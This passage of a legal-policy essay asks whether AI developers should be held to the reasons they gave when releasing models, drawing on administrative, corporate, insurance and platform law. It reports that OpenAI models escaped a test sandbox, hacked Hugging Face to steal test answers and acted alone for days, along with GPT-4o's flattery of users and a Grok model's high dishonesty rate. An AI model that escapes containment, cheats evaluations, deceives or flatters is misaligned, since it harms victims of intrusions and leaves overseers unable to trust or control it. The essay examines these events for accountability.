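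Mowshowitz makes a better objection than the one about wording. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no proof of autonomy. If uncertainty calls for caution in the first case, it should in the second. OpenAI might have answered that there was no autonomy level to rule out, because its framework lists long-range autonomy as a topic still under research and sets no tested threshold for it. But the company did not explain in the card why it used two standards of proof, and a court applying the *State Farm* test to an agency would probably have asked for an explanation.

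The contemporaneous-reasons rule would not have changed much here. OpenAI published its reading of the framework on the day of the release, so that reading was a reason given at the time, even though it reinterpreted a document almost ten months old. The spokesperson's later remark about internal experts counts as an elaboration if the experts reached their view before February 5. A reviewer could check this because the framework requires OpenAI to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If the group first considered autonomy after the Midas Project complained, its opinion would be a new reason, and the proxy tests alone would have to justify the release.

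The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Doing so would have been easy and would have let outsiders object to the change before OpenAI had a finished model. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it beforehand, and had instead called it ambiguous. SB 53 requires a company that openly changes its framework to justify that new decision, but a company that calls the change a clarification can claim to have meant the same thing all along.

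### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and two frameworks

Even under the interpretation OpenAI argued for in February, later models needed the misalignment safeguards if they both were rated High for cybersecurity and had long-range autonomy.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model it had rated High, and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a locked-down test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reports that the models apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's February argument and asked, "so where are the safeguards now."

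After the break-in, OpenAI could hardly reuse its argument about GPT-5.3-Codex for GPT-5.6. The break-in does not show that the argument was wrong for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different and weaker model. Because OpenAI had put the argument in writing, its critics could point out that the break-in had ruled it out for GPT-5.6.

Several experts told Nolan that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether they had, but said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts but admitted that the wording left room for dispute, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". That phrase appears in only one of the framework's two definitions of Critical. Under the other, a model qualifies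 if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Whether the break-in met that definition depends partly on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the methods were.

Even if the models were Critical, OpenAI's original High rating could have been reasonable given the evidence available when it released GPT-5.6. A reviewer would need the date of the break-in. If OpenAI knew about the break-in before the release, it belongs in the decision record. If not, it is relevant to whether the model should have stayed available and how OpenAI should have used its models internally. OpenAI did make a new decision about its internal work in August, when it tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI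 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). These steps don't show whether OpenAI thought its original rating of GPT-5.6 was correct.

A separate dispute concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to comply with SB 53. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning it a tier from one to three for each, with particular safeguards required at every tier. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

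OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had published ratings for these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach. It said the newer framework explained how its existing practices corresponded to particular legal requirements.

OpenAI seems to be arguing that a Preparedness rating can substitute for a risk tier. This interpretation of the newer framework explains at most part of the omission. Both frameworks cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for manipulation or loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and it listed autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as research topics. Readers therefore could not have worked out from a cyber rating how OpenAI had judged the risk of losing control of Astra.

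OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of the cards. If it now produced assessments dated before each release, they would be an elaboration, and the only remaining complaint would be that it had not published them. If it assigned the tiers only after the complaint, they could support a new decision to keep the models available but could not have influenced the releases. The Food and Drug Administration was in a similar position in *White Lion*, where it had not read the marketing plans. Low tiers assigned later would suggest that OpenAI's omission did no harm, but they would not show that it had followed its framework on time.

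The contemporaneous-reasons rule would therefore not affect the allegation that something was missing, but it would limit how OpenAI could answer it. The company could rely on the ratings it had published and any tiers it had already assigned, but not on an assessment written in reply to the Midas Project.

Astra is a harder case because OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk Critical and released it anyway. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development only until it had specified safeguards for that level, and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached it. To judge the release, a reviewer would need to know which version was in force that day and which safeguards OpenAI had already specified. If OpenAI relaxed or completed the rules only afterwards, the later version could not justify the release, even if its rules were better.

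### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50 per cent limit

The rule's meaning was much clearer in a dispute about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI wrote in its *Risk Management Framework*, dated August 20, 2025, that it would accept the risk of deploying a system if the system's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was "less than 1 out of 2". The benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt pushes it to lie. In one item, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and answers a tourist who asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

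xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) followed six days later, for a new model that writes software. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. It said this did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The company also judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low, partly because the model was less capable than the earlier Grok 4 in areas such as biology and hacking.

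*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's findings, attributes to xAI the position that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. xAI did not write that. In the card, it argued that a high score mattered less for this model, and it did not mention the limit. That argument is a claim about risk. It does not answer the charge that xAI broke its framework, because the limit applied to "system deployment" and contained no exception for coding.

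xAI discounted the MASK result because it did not expect many people to use the model for general chat. This reasoning deserves more respect as an argument about risk, but it has problems. xAI wrote in the same card that people *could* use the model that way, and gave this as its reason for running much the same tests as it had on Grok 4. Gallagher argues that loss of control may be a greater danger when a model acts as an agent, using tools and editing files, than when it only chats. A programmer who leaves an agent to work alone also has a strong interest in whether it reports honestly on what it did.

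MASK may still be a poor measure of that interest. A model that pretends the zoo has mammoths is following an instruction to promote the zoo, which is weak evidence about whether it would conceal a failed test from a programmer. xAI also ran MASK without the software that lets the model act as an agent. Two other tests in the card were closer to the intended use. The model answered 17 per cent of the requests in a test of malicious tasks for agents, and attackers hijacked it in 26.9 per cent of attempts in the other. xAI clearly broke its limit on MASK, but the danger is hard to judge because the framework set no limit for these two tests, which seem more useful.

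In the closing pages of the framework, xAI wrote that the benefits of a particular kind of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Its example was giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted users who would help defenders more than attackers. xAI could have used this reasoning to argue that the benefits of a fast coding model outweighed a bad honesty score, but in the card it argued only that the risk was low.

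The contemporaneous-reasons rule would matter if xAI later relied on that clause. xAI's reason at the time was that the model's intended use made the score unimportant, and a reviewer would judge the release on that reason. Weighing benefits against risks is a separate judgment, much as doubt about DACA's legality was a separate ground from illegality. xAI could use that judgment to defend the original release only if its records showed that someone had made it beforehand.

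In The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch and pointed out the breach, accuses xAI of "trying to do so quietly". The accusation is partly fair. xAI published the score and an excuse for it, but readers had to find the limit in another document. If xAI had put the two numbers side by side, it would have had to explain why it was making an exception six days after adopting the rule.

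xAI's next releases came close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a later model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent, or 63 per cent when the model answers without reasoning first. The limit did not specify which setting counted. Gallagher puts another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49 per cent. These scores may mean that xAI had begun to take the limit seriously, or only that it had learned to lower the score. Either way, neither the scores nor xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and dated December 30, can justify the August release. SB 53 was not yet in force in August, so xAI had broken a promise but had not violated that law.

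### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the second explanation

xAI and OpenAI at least published reasons with their coding models. Google published an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model reasons for longer before answering, on February 12, 2026. Mowshowitz complained that it came with no discussion of safety whatsoever.

Gallagher's account of the dispute comes from the Midas Project, which was a party to it. Google had committed in its Frontier Safety Framework to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model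 applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run "additional safety evaluations", which had shown the model to be "safe to launch".

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. Google could have developed the two separately, or improved Deep Think without replacing its underlying model.

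The wording Gallagher quotes refers to performance, and more than doubling a score on a demanding reasoning test looks material. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since a model that reasons for longer should beat the ordinary version. Google could also say that its commitment concerned dangerous capabilities, and that a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming more useful to a terrorist. But the point of evaluating the model again was presumably to find out whether better reasoning had also made it more dangerous.

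Google's two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since it may have relied mainly on the old evaluations and run a few extra ones to be safe. But the answers support the release in different ways. The first, that the old tests were good enough for the new version, fails if Google had changed the underlying model. The second would still hold in that case, because it relies on tests of the version people were using.

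Whether the additional evaluations were a reason for the launch depends on when Google ran them and who saw the results. If the people who approved the launch had seen the results, Google's second answer is an elaboration. It would resemble the security agency's explanation in *Olivares*, which came late but described files from before the decision. If Google ran the tests after February 12, or if the people who approved the launch never saw the results, the tests were not a reason for the launch. They would still be good evidence about whether the model was safe, and could support a new decision to keep it available. Google's phrase "safe to launch" could refer to tests done before or after the launch.

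The rule would have made the most difference for this release. Without it, a reviewer might reasonably stop after learning that the additional tests had gone well. Under the rule, she would ask Google for the dated test reports and the record of approval. If these did not exist before the launch, she would have to judge the release on the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, and ask whether Google could reliably learn anything from them about a system that had improved so much. She might find that Google had released a safe model on an inadequate basis.

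### GPT-4o and an admitted mistake

OpenAI later gave a different kind of account of its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The release notes mentioned better handling of memory and problem-solving, and subtle changes to how the model responded. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The relevant commitment was the rule against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Nobody disputed what the rule meant or that the updated model fell short of it. No safety threshold applied, because the Preparedness Framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from it ten days before the update.

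On April 29, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which blamed the model's flattery on too much reliance on short-term feedback from users. It did not explain why the company had released the model. OpenAI gave its reasons on May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had looked good in standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company had put the users' reaction ahead of the testers' doubts, a decision it now described as "the wrong call".

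If the May account is accurate, it is an elaboration, because OpenAI described evidence and a choice that it said dated from before the launch, without offering a better argument for the update. The new decision was to withdraw the update. The rule would let a reviewer use everything in the May post, including the parts that hurt OpenAI.

An admission is more believable than a defence because a company gains less by inventing it. But OpenAI wrote this one after a week of public ridicule, and trusting users too much is a less embarrassing explanation than some others, such as a rush to release. The trial results and the testers' comments would settle most of the doubt if they are dated before April 25.

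Even if OpenAI's account is true, it does not justify the release. The company had told its models not to flatter people, then launched a model without testing it for flattery, although some of its own testers were uneasy. An agency that ignored such an obvious part of the problem would probably lose under *State Farm*, even if it later described its reasoning honestly.

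## How the law treats later reasons from private decision makers

Private companies can usually defend an old decision with whatever argument works best now, because American private law has no general rule that holds them to the reasons they had at the time. It does limit the later reasons that some decision makers can use, including directors who fight off a takeover and insurers who refuse a claim. European law requires online platforms to state their reasons when they remove a post.

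### Directors and the business judgment rule

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the usual standard for boards. Under the *business judgment rule*, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Unless a stockholder rebuts this presumption, the court upholds any decision that has a "rational business purpose". According to *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, a guide by the law firm RAM LLP, judges look at how the board reached its decision rather than how the decision turned out.

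Directors need not have stated that purpose, and judges can supply one themselves. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a stockholder in the Chicago Cubs sued because the team would not install lights for night games. He alleged that its president, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. The Illinois judges said that a run-down neighbourhood might keep fans away and lower the value of the ballpark. They dismissed the case without asking whether Wrigley had considered either point, much as the Supreme Court supplied reasons for the cable television law in *Beach*.

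Good arguments support this leniency. Judges know less about business than directors do, and they see a risky decision only after it has failed. Stockholders who dislike a board's decisions can sell their shares or vote the directors out.

Suppose stockholders of the company in the earlier example sued its directors over the break-in. The directors could argue that equally capable models were free to download, and a court would probably not care that nobody had raised this before the release. But the presumption protects only directors who informed themselves, so the board's records would still matter. The rule does not determine what the company owes the victim of the break-in, and directors have a separate duty of oversight.

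Judges sometimes examine directors' real reasons even under this rule. The directors of the supermarket chain Market Basket suspended and later dismissed its chief executive. After a three-day trial, the Delaware courts found that problems with the business were not the reason, but said directors may consider other parts of a chief executive's job. The courts upheld the dismissal because the directors had acted in good faith.

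### Takeover defences

Courts are less trusting when directors may be protecting their own positions. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), Mesa offered cash for about 37 per cent of the oil company Unocal and planned to pay the remaining stockholders in risky debt. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy shares from everyone except Mesa. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the board's offer, but required the directors to show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. The court imposed this test because of the "omnipresent specter" that directors might act in their own interests.

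If directors have to prove that they saw a threat, it matters when they saw it. In March 2020, after the share price of the pipeline company Williams had fallen from about $24 to $8, its board adopted a *poison pill*, a plan that makes it ruinously expensive for an investor to acquire more than a set percentage of the company, here only 5 per cent. When stockholders sued, Williams defended the plan partly by citing its trouble with two activist investors between 2013 and 2016.

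The Delaware Court of Chancery (2021) rejected that explanation. The board had not discussed the earlier activists at either meeting where it considered the plan, and the director who proposed it testified that they were not a motivating force. The court held that directors cannot justify their conduct by "threats that they never identified or beliefs they did not hold".

Under the Chenery rule, the court would have considered the reasons in the board's documents. The minutes and press release presented the plan partly as a defence against takeovers. But the court found that this was not the plan's purpose either, and that these lawyer-drafted papers did not reflect what the board intended. Emails and testimony showed that the directors wanted to keep activists away during the pandemic, although they knew of no particular activist planning anything. The court thought this fear too general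 and ordered the board to withdraw the plan.

This approach can expose a false reason that was recorded when the decision was made, but it relies on witnesses who have had months to think about the lawsuit. The court acknowledged that they may remember events "through the lens of newly crafted litigation positions". The five directors who testified gave somewhat different accounts of the purpose. The testimony in *Williams* was believable mainly because so much of it hurt the directors' case.

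A Delaware judge had been slightly more forgiving in 2000. A packaging company facing a hostile bid had raised the vote needed to change its bylaws, supposedly because stockholders might be confused. The judge thought the company had come up with this reason for the lawsuit. He did not let analysis prepared for trial make up for the directors' poor deliberations, but he still let them try to prove that the new voting requirement was fair.

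Directors can satisfy the stricter test if their reasons were real. UIP, a property company, had two equal owners who could not agree on a board. One of them, Marion Coster, asked a court to appoint a custodian with full control of the company. The board then sold shares to a senior employee, which cut her stake from half to a third and ended the deadlock. In *Coster v. UIP* (2023), the Delaware courts required the board to have faced a threat that was "real and not pretextual". They found that it had, because appointing a custodian might have let UIP's business partners end contracts the company depended on.

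The trial judge found some of the directors' motives problematic but accepted these reasons as genuine, not "post-hoc justifications". UIP had long promised the employee a stake under a succession plan that predated the dispute. That history made its explanation more believable than Williams's, but it does not show how much each motive influenced the directors.

### Insurers that refuse benefits

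Many Americans get health or disability insurance through an employer's benefit plan. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires a plan that refuses a claim to give "specific reasons" in writing and offer a "full and fair review". Some courts have concluded that the plan may not give new reasons for the refusal once the claimant sues.

A leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012). Blue Shield refused to pay for Jeanene Harlick's residential treatment for anorexia nervosa, saying her plan did not cover that type of care. The court held that California law required the insurer to cover medically necessary treatment. Blue Shield then wanted to contest whether her treatment had been necessary, which it had not done when it refused her claim. The court would not allow this unless Harlick had waived her objection. She had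 not, so Blue Shield had to pay.

Judge Paez (2022) applied the same rule to a disability claim in *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston*. Vicki Collier, an insurance sales agent, stopped working because pain limited how long she could sit and type. Lincoln refused her claim twice, relying mainly on doctors who thought she could work full time. After she sued, Lincoln's lawyers argued for the first time that she was not credible, and that her own doctors had relied on her reports of pain instead of objective evidence. The trial judge agreed. The Ninth Circuit reversed and told him to consider only the reasons Lincoln had given before the lawsuit.

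Both sides had agreed that the trial judge should decide for himself, without deferring to Lincoln, whether the refusal was correct, so the delegation argument for the Chenery rule hardly applied. Paez relied mainly on fairness. If Lincoln had questioned Collier's honesty while it was considering her claim, she could have sent more evidence, but by the time of the trial, the judge was generally limited to the file Lincoln had compiled.

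The attack on her credibility was clearly new. The argument about objective evidence is harder to classify. Lincoln had already written in its second letter that her file lacked examination findings and test results showing symptoms severe enough to stop her working, so it could reasonably have called its later argument an elaboration.

ERISA also lets an insurer add a reason during the plan's internal appeal, if it tells the claimant and gives her a reasonable chance to respond. This meets the fairness objection without holding the insurer to its first explanation.

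Paez cited similar rulings from five other federal appeals courts, including a 1992 Seventh Circuit case, but not all of those courts apply the rule consistently. In *Dorris v. Unum Life Insurance* (2020), the Seventh Circuit treated a judge's independent review as a decision about whether the claimant was entitled to benefits. So she had to prove that she met the policy's conditions, and could lose on one that the insurer had not relied on. This protects the plan from paying invalid claims, but the claimant may have to guess which conditions will matter.

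Harlick got the money, but a claimant who defeats the stated reason does not always get it. LexBlog's *Ninth Circuit* describes a case in which Cigna sent a patient the same brief explanation in every refusal letter, without mentioning the plan definition it needed to apply. The court sent the claim back for Cigna to reconsider under that definition. Cigna could presumably refuse again, much as the SEC did in 1945. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit still quoted both *Harlick* and *Collier* on why claimants need specific reasons.

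### Changing grounds in a contract dispute

Some American courts limit new reasons in contract cases under a doctrine called *mend the hold*, an old wrestling term for getting a better grip on an opponent. In *Railway Company v. McCarthy* (1877), a railway had blamed a shortage of cars when it failed to ship cattle on a Sunday. In court it argued instead that a state law against Sunday work would have made the journey illegal. The Supreme Court treated this as an afterthought and held that a party who has given one reason for its conduct may not switch to another once litigation has begun.

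In *Harbor Insurance v. Continental Bank* (1990), Judge Richard Posner later connected the doctrine with the duty to perform a contract in good faith. He objected to a party that invents one excuse, makes the other side spend money defeating it, and then tries another. This argument is strongest when the first excuse was a sham. A company that honestly misunderstood its contract has behaved less badly, although its opponent may have wasted just as much money.

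Ordinary contract law often allows later reasons. In *College Point Boat Corp. v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court said that someone sued for breaking a contract can usually rely on a legal excuse that existed at the time, even if they did not know about it. The court is deciding what each side owed the other, so what they were thinking at the time may not matter. State courts therefore differ on the mend-the-hold doctrine. Some apply it broadly, while others require proof that the other side relied on the first reason and was harmed as a result.

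The Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted for sales of goods, has a narrower rule. A buyer who rejects a delivery without mentioning a defect may lose the right to raise it later if a reasonable inspection would have revealed it and the seller could have fixed it after a prompt warning. This rule is easier to defend than a general ban on new arguments because the buyer's silence took away the seller's chance to fix the defect.

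### Evidence found after a dismissal

In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), the Supreme Court had to decide how to treat a valid reason for a dismissal that the employer discovered only afterward. Christine McKennon was 62 and had worked for the newspaper company for about 30 years when it dismissed her, supposedly to cut costs. She sued for age discrimination. While questioning her under oath, the company's lawyers learned that she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home. She said she wanted them for protection because she feared losing her job. The company said it would have dismissed her immediately if it had known.

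The lower courts thought this defeated her claim, but all nine justices disagreed. They assumed for the appeal that the company had dismissed her because of her age, and held that it "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". Her misconduct therefore did not make the dismissal legal.

Misconduct discovered later could still reduce what she received. In general, the justices said, such an employee should not get her job back, or pay for future years, from an employer that could now lawfully dismiss her. She should normally get back pay only up to the date the employer discovered the misconduct. To limit the remedy, the employer must prove that it *would* have dismissed her for the misconduct alone, not just that it could have.

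The documents could not explain why the company fired McKennon, but they mattered to whether it should have to take her back. Judging a model's release differs in a similar way from judging whether the model should stay available. Unlike a developer releasing a model, though, McKennon's employer had broken a law about motives.

The ruling gives employers a reason to search an employee's past for misconduct after she sues. The justices took this concern seriously but thought judges could deter abuse by controlling the exchange of evidence and making employers pay costs.

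### Platforms that remove content

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to explain their decision when they remove a post or restrict an account. As Brandes describes it, the company must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" covering the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied, why the content fell under that term, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

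A platform must give the user its statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect, so the user has a dated record of them. But Article 17 does not stop the platform from giving a different reason if the user complains or sues. Whether the statement limits a later defence therefore depends on other law and on how detailed the statement is.

Brandes examined what platforms write. He first compared the database's submission form, which has 35 fields, with ten questions he thinks a decision record should answer. The form had room for full answers to four questions and partial answers to two. It had no place for why the case was in doubt, what the restriction depended on, whether someone else could repeat the decision from the record, or how to challenge it. The lack of a field for appeals does not show that platforms break Article 17, because they may have explained how to appeal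 in the notice to the user, which he did not see.

He then put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took one statement from each until he had 25. Nearly all dated from November 2, 2026. A language model graded them using written rules, and he checked the grades. In 18 of the 25, the platform wrote nothing in its own words about why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. Most of these 18 repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule.

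The other seven gave at least some reason. One platform had rejected a picture for a "Photo Quality Issue", which gives little idea of what was wrong with it. A better statement named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Brandes adopted a stricter reading after seeing 13 of the statements. On that reading, only the statement about the extension was specific enough, and the number of failures rose from 18 to 24, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a reason. Another platform had typed the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts.

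The sample is too small to show how common the problem is across billions of decisions. It also gave a national marketplace the same weight as a service with far more users, and no independent person repeated the grading. But the result at least contradicts Brandes's prediction, recorded in the protocol, that most platforms would fully explain how their rule applied.

Vague statements also make later reasons harder to exclude. If a platform says only that a photo broke its quality rules, it can later claim that the photo was blurred, too dark or badly cropped, and present any of these as an elaboration. If it says at the time that the photo was blurred, the user can send a sharper one or prove that the original was not blurred.

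### What the exceptions have in common

In these exceptions, the decision maker has power over someone else's interests, a duty to give reasons, or a conflict of interest. Lincoln had all three when it refused Collier's claim. It controlled whether she received disability payments, had to state specific reasons, and saved money by refusing.

Power is the least distinctive of the three. Directors have power over stockholders' money even when the business judgment rule protects their decisions, and the law mostly leaves stockholders to protect themselves by selling or voting. Courts applied stricter review in *Unocal* and *Coster* because the directors might have been protecting their own control, and in *Coster* the directors had also weakened a stockholder's vote. Power seems to justify closer review mainly when the people affected cannot easily protect themselves.

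A duty to give reasons is a clearer trigger for limiting later ones, because courts can treat a reason withheld until the lawsuit as a breach of that duty. But legislators can require reasons without deciding what happens when a company changes them, as they did in Article 17. Conversely, under the mend the hold doctrine, a railway that had no duty to explain itself could still lose the right to change its explanation, because it had given one to someone it owed performance.

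The people these exceptions protect also had a legal relationship with the decision maker before the dispute, as stockholders, insured workers, employees, contract partners or users. In the earlier example, the novice used a company's model to break into the victim's network, and the victim may never have dealt with that company.

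## Whether the arguments hold for AI developers

The arguments for the Chenery rule assume a decision maker that holds public power and that courts have some reason to trust. An AI developer is a private company with a financial interest in its own decision. Because of these differences, some of the five arguments fail and others become stronger.

### Delegation and political accountability

Frankfurter's main argument, that a court must not take over a job Congress gave to an agency, does not apply to most AI releases. No legislature gave developers the job of deciding whether the public should have their models. Developers are free to release models because no law forbids it, so a regulator who considers a reason the developer did not give at release is not taking over a job assigned to the developer.

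One can reply that recent laws have changed this. SB 53 lets developers choose their thresholds and safeguards and gives those choices legal force. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If legislators have in effect adopted the industry's rules, perhaps a company should justify its use of those rules as an agency would.

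The reply is only partly right. SB 53 gives developers no new power, because they could already write frameworks and release models. The SEC had to decide on the public's behalf whether a plan was fair, but SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage risk, not to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The reply does support a narrower rule. If the law relies on a company's framework because the company knows its models best, the company should not reinterpret the framework after a release to fit what it did.

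Gallagher thinks companies should not write the standards. She points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under the SEC's supervision. If legislators copied that system for AI, they would delegate judgment to the body that wrote the standards, and developers would be ordinary regulated companies.

The argument from delegation is stronger inside a company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve any report that relies largely on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

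In the earlier example, the claim that equally capable models were free to download is a marginal risk argument. If the company had a policy like Anthropic's and its press office first made this argument after the break-in, the press office would be making a judgment that the policy reserved for the directors and trustees. They could object on much the same ground as Frankfurter.

The argument from political accountability applies only partly to AI developers. Nobody elects the head of an AI company, and Eidelson does not extend his argument even to independent agencies. But voters and legislators can change the law, and some of the reasons a company gives for a release are stronger grounds for doing so than others. If a company says its tests found that the model gave novices no real help, it is telling the public that the release was harmless. When it says instead that others would have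 released the same thing anyway, it is admitting that its model may be dangerous and that it cannot remove the danger alone. If it admits this only after an accident, legislators learn about the problem late.

Anthropic partly accepts this point in its policy. It promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. This promise helps the public only if Anthropic publishes the acknowledgment, so the argument from political accountability gives little support to a rule about confidential reasons.

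### Care under commercial pressure

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives some direct evidence that explaining a decision makes a developer more careful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and wanted to explain in writing to its board and the public why it believed the safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky worked on the document and found that gathering the information in one place showed where the safeguards were weakest. Later, when staff considered changing the filters that block dangerous requests, or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

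This is what one would expect if the argument from care is right. Before they decided, the staff expected to have to explain themselves, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that accountability helps when people expect it beforehand. But the evidence is one insider's account of a process he helped to run, and he does not name a risky change that anyone abandoned because of that process.

Commercial pressure could easily outweigh this effect. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept lower returns. Competition also leaves less time to write down the reasons. Staff who draft the reasons after executives have set the launch date are in the same position as Tetlock's participants who had already committed themselves.

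Even Anthropic's policy allows the full assessment of a model to follow its release. The company publishes its fullest statements of reasons, called Risk Reports, every three to six months and not with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it promises only to discuss how the model changes the earlier analysis.

But commercial pressure does not always determine what developers do. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed its S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public.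 Anthropic therefore had a strong interest in showing growth, though it may also have wanted to avoid an accident before the sale. One pause is weak evidence, but the argument from care requires only that better reasoning could change some decisions, and this may have been one of them.

### Reliability and fairness

A developer defending a release usually has more money at stake than an agency's officials do, and it controls most of the evidence about what it knew. Reviewers therefore have even more cause to distrust a reason the developer first gives after something has gone wrong.

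The same pressure can distort reasons stated at the time. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and would pause if necessary. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not put the safeguards for the next thresholds in place without a long pause or something close to one. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have badly damaged the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, though he is not a neutral observer.

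In one of those calls, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold called AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a model reached it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's sabotage risks as a precaution. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had made a dated, public announcement and been open about its weakness, but an outsider still could not know how much the consequences of the opposite answer had influenced the decision.

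The argument from reliability therefore supports excluding a developer's later reasons, but it doesn't support trusting the early ones. Courts defer to an agency's reasonable judgments partly because Congress chose the agency to decide, but Congress did not choose the developer. A reviewer could hold the developer to what it said about novices and still repeat the tests herself.

Whether it is unfair to let a company change its reasons depends on who relied on them. An outside evaluator who spends months disproving the company's claim about novices, only to hear that the claim never mattered, has the same complaint as someone challenging an agency. A customer who chose the model because of its stated safeguards has a similar complaint. But the owner of the hacked network probably never read the company's reasons, and her claim for damages may not depend on them.

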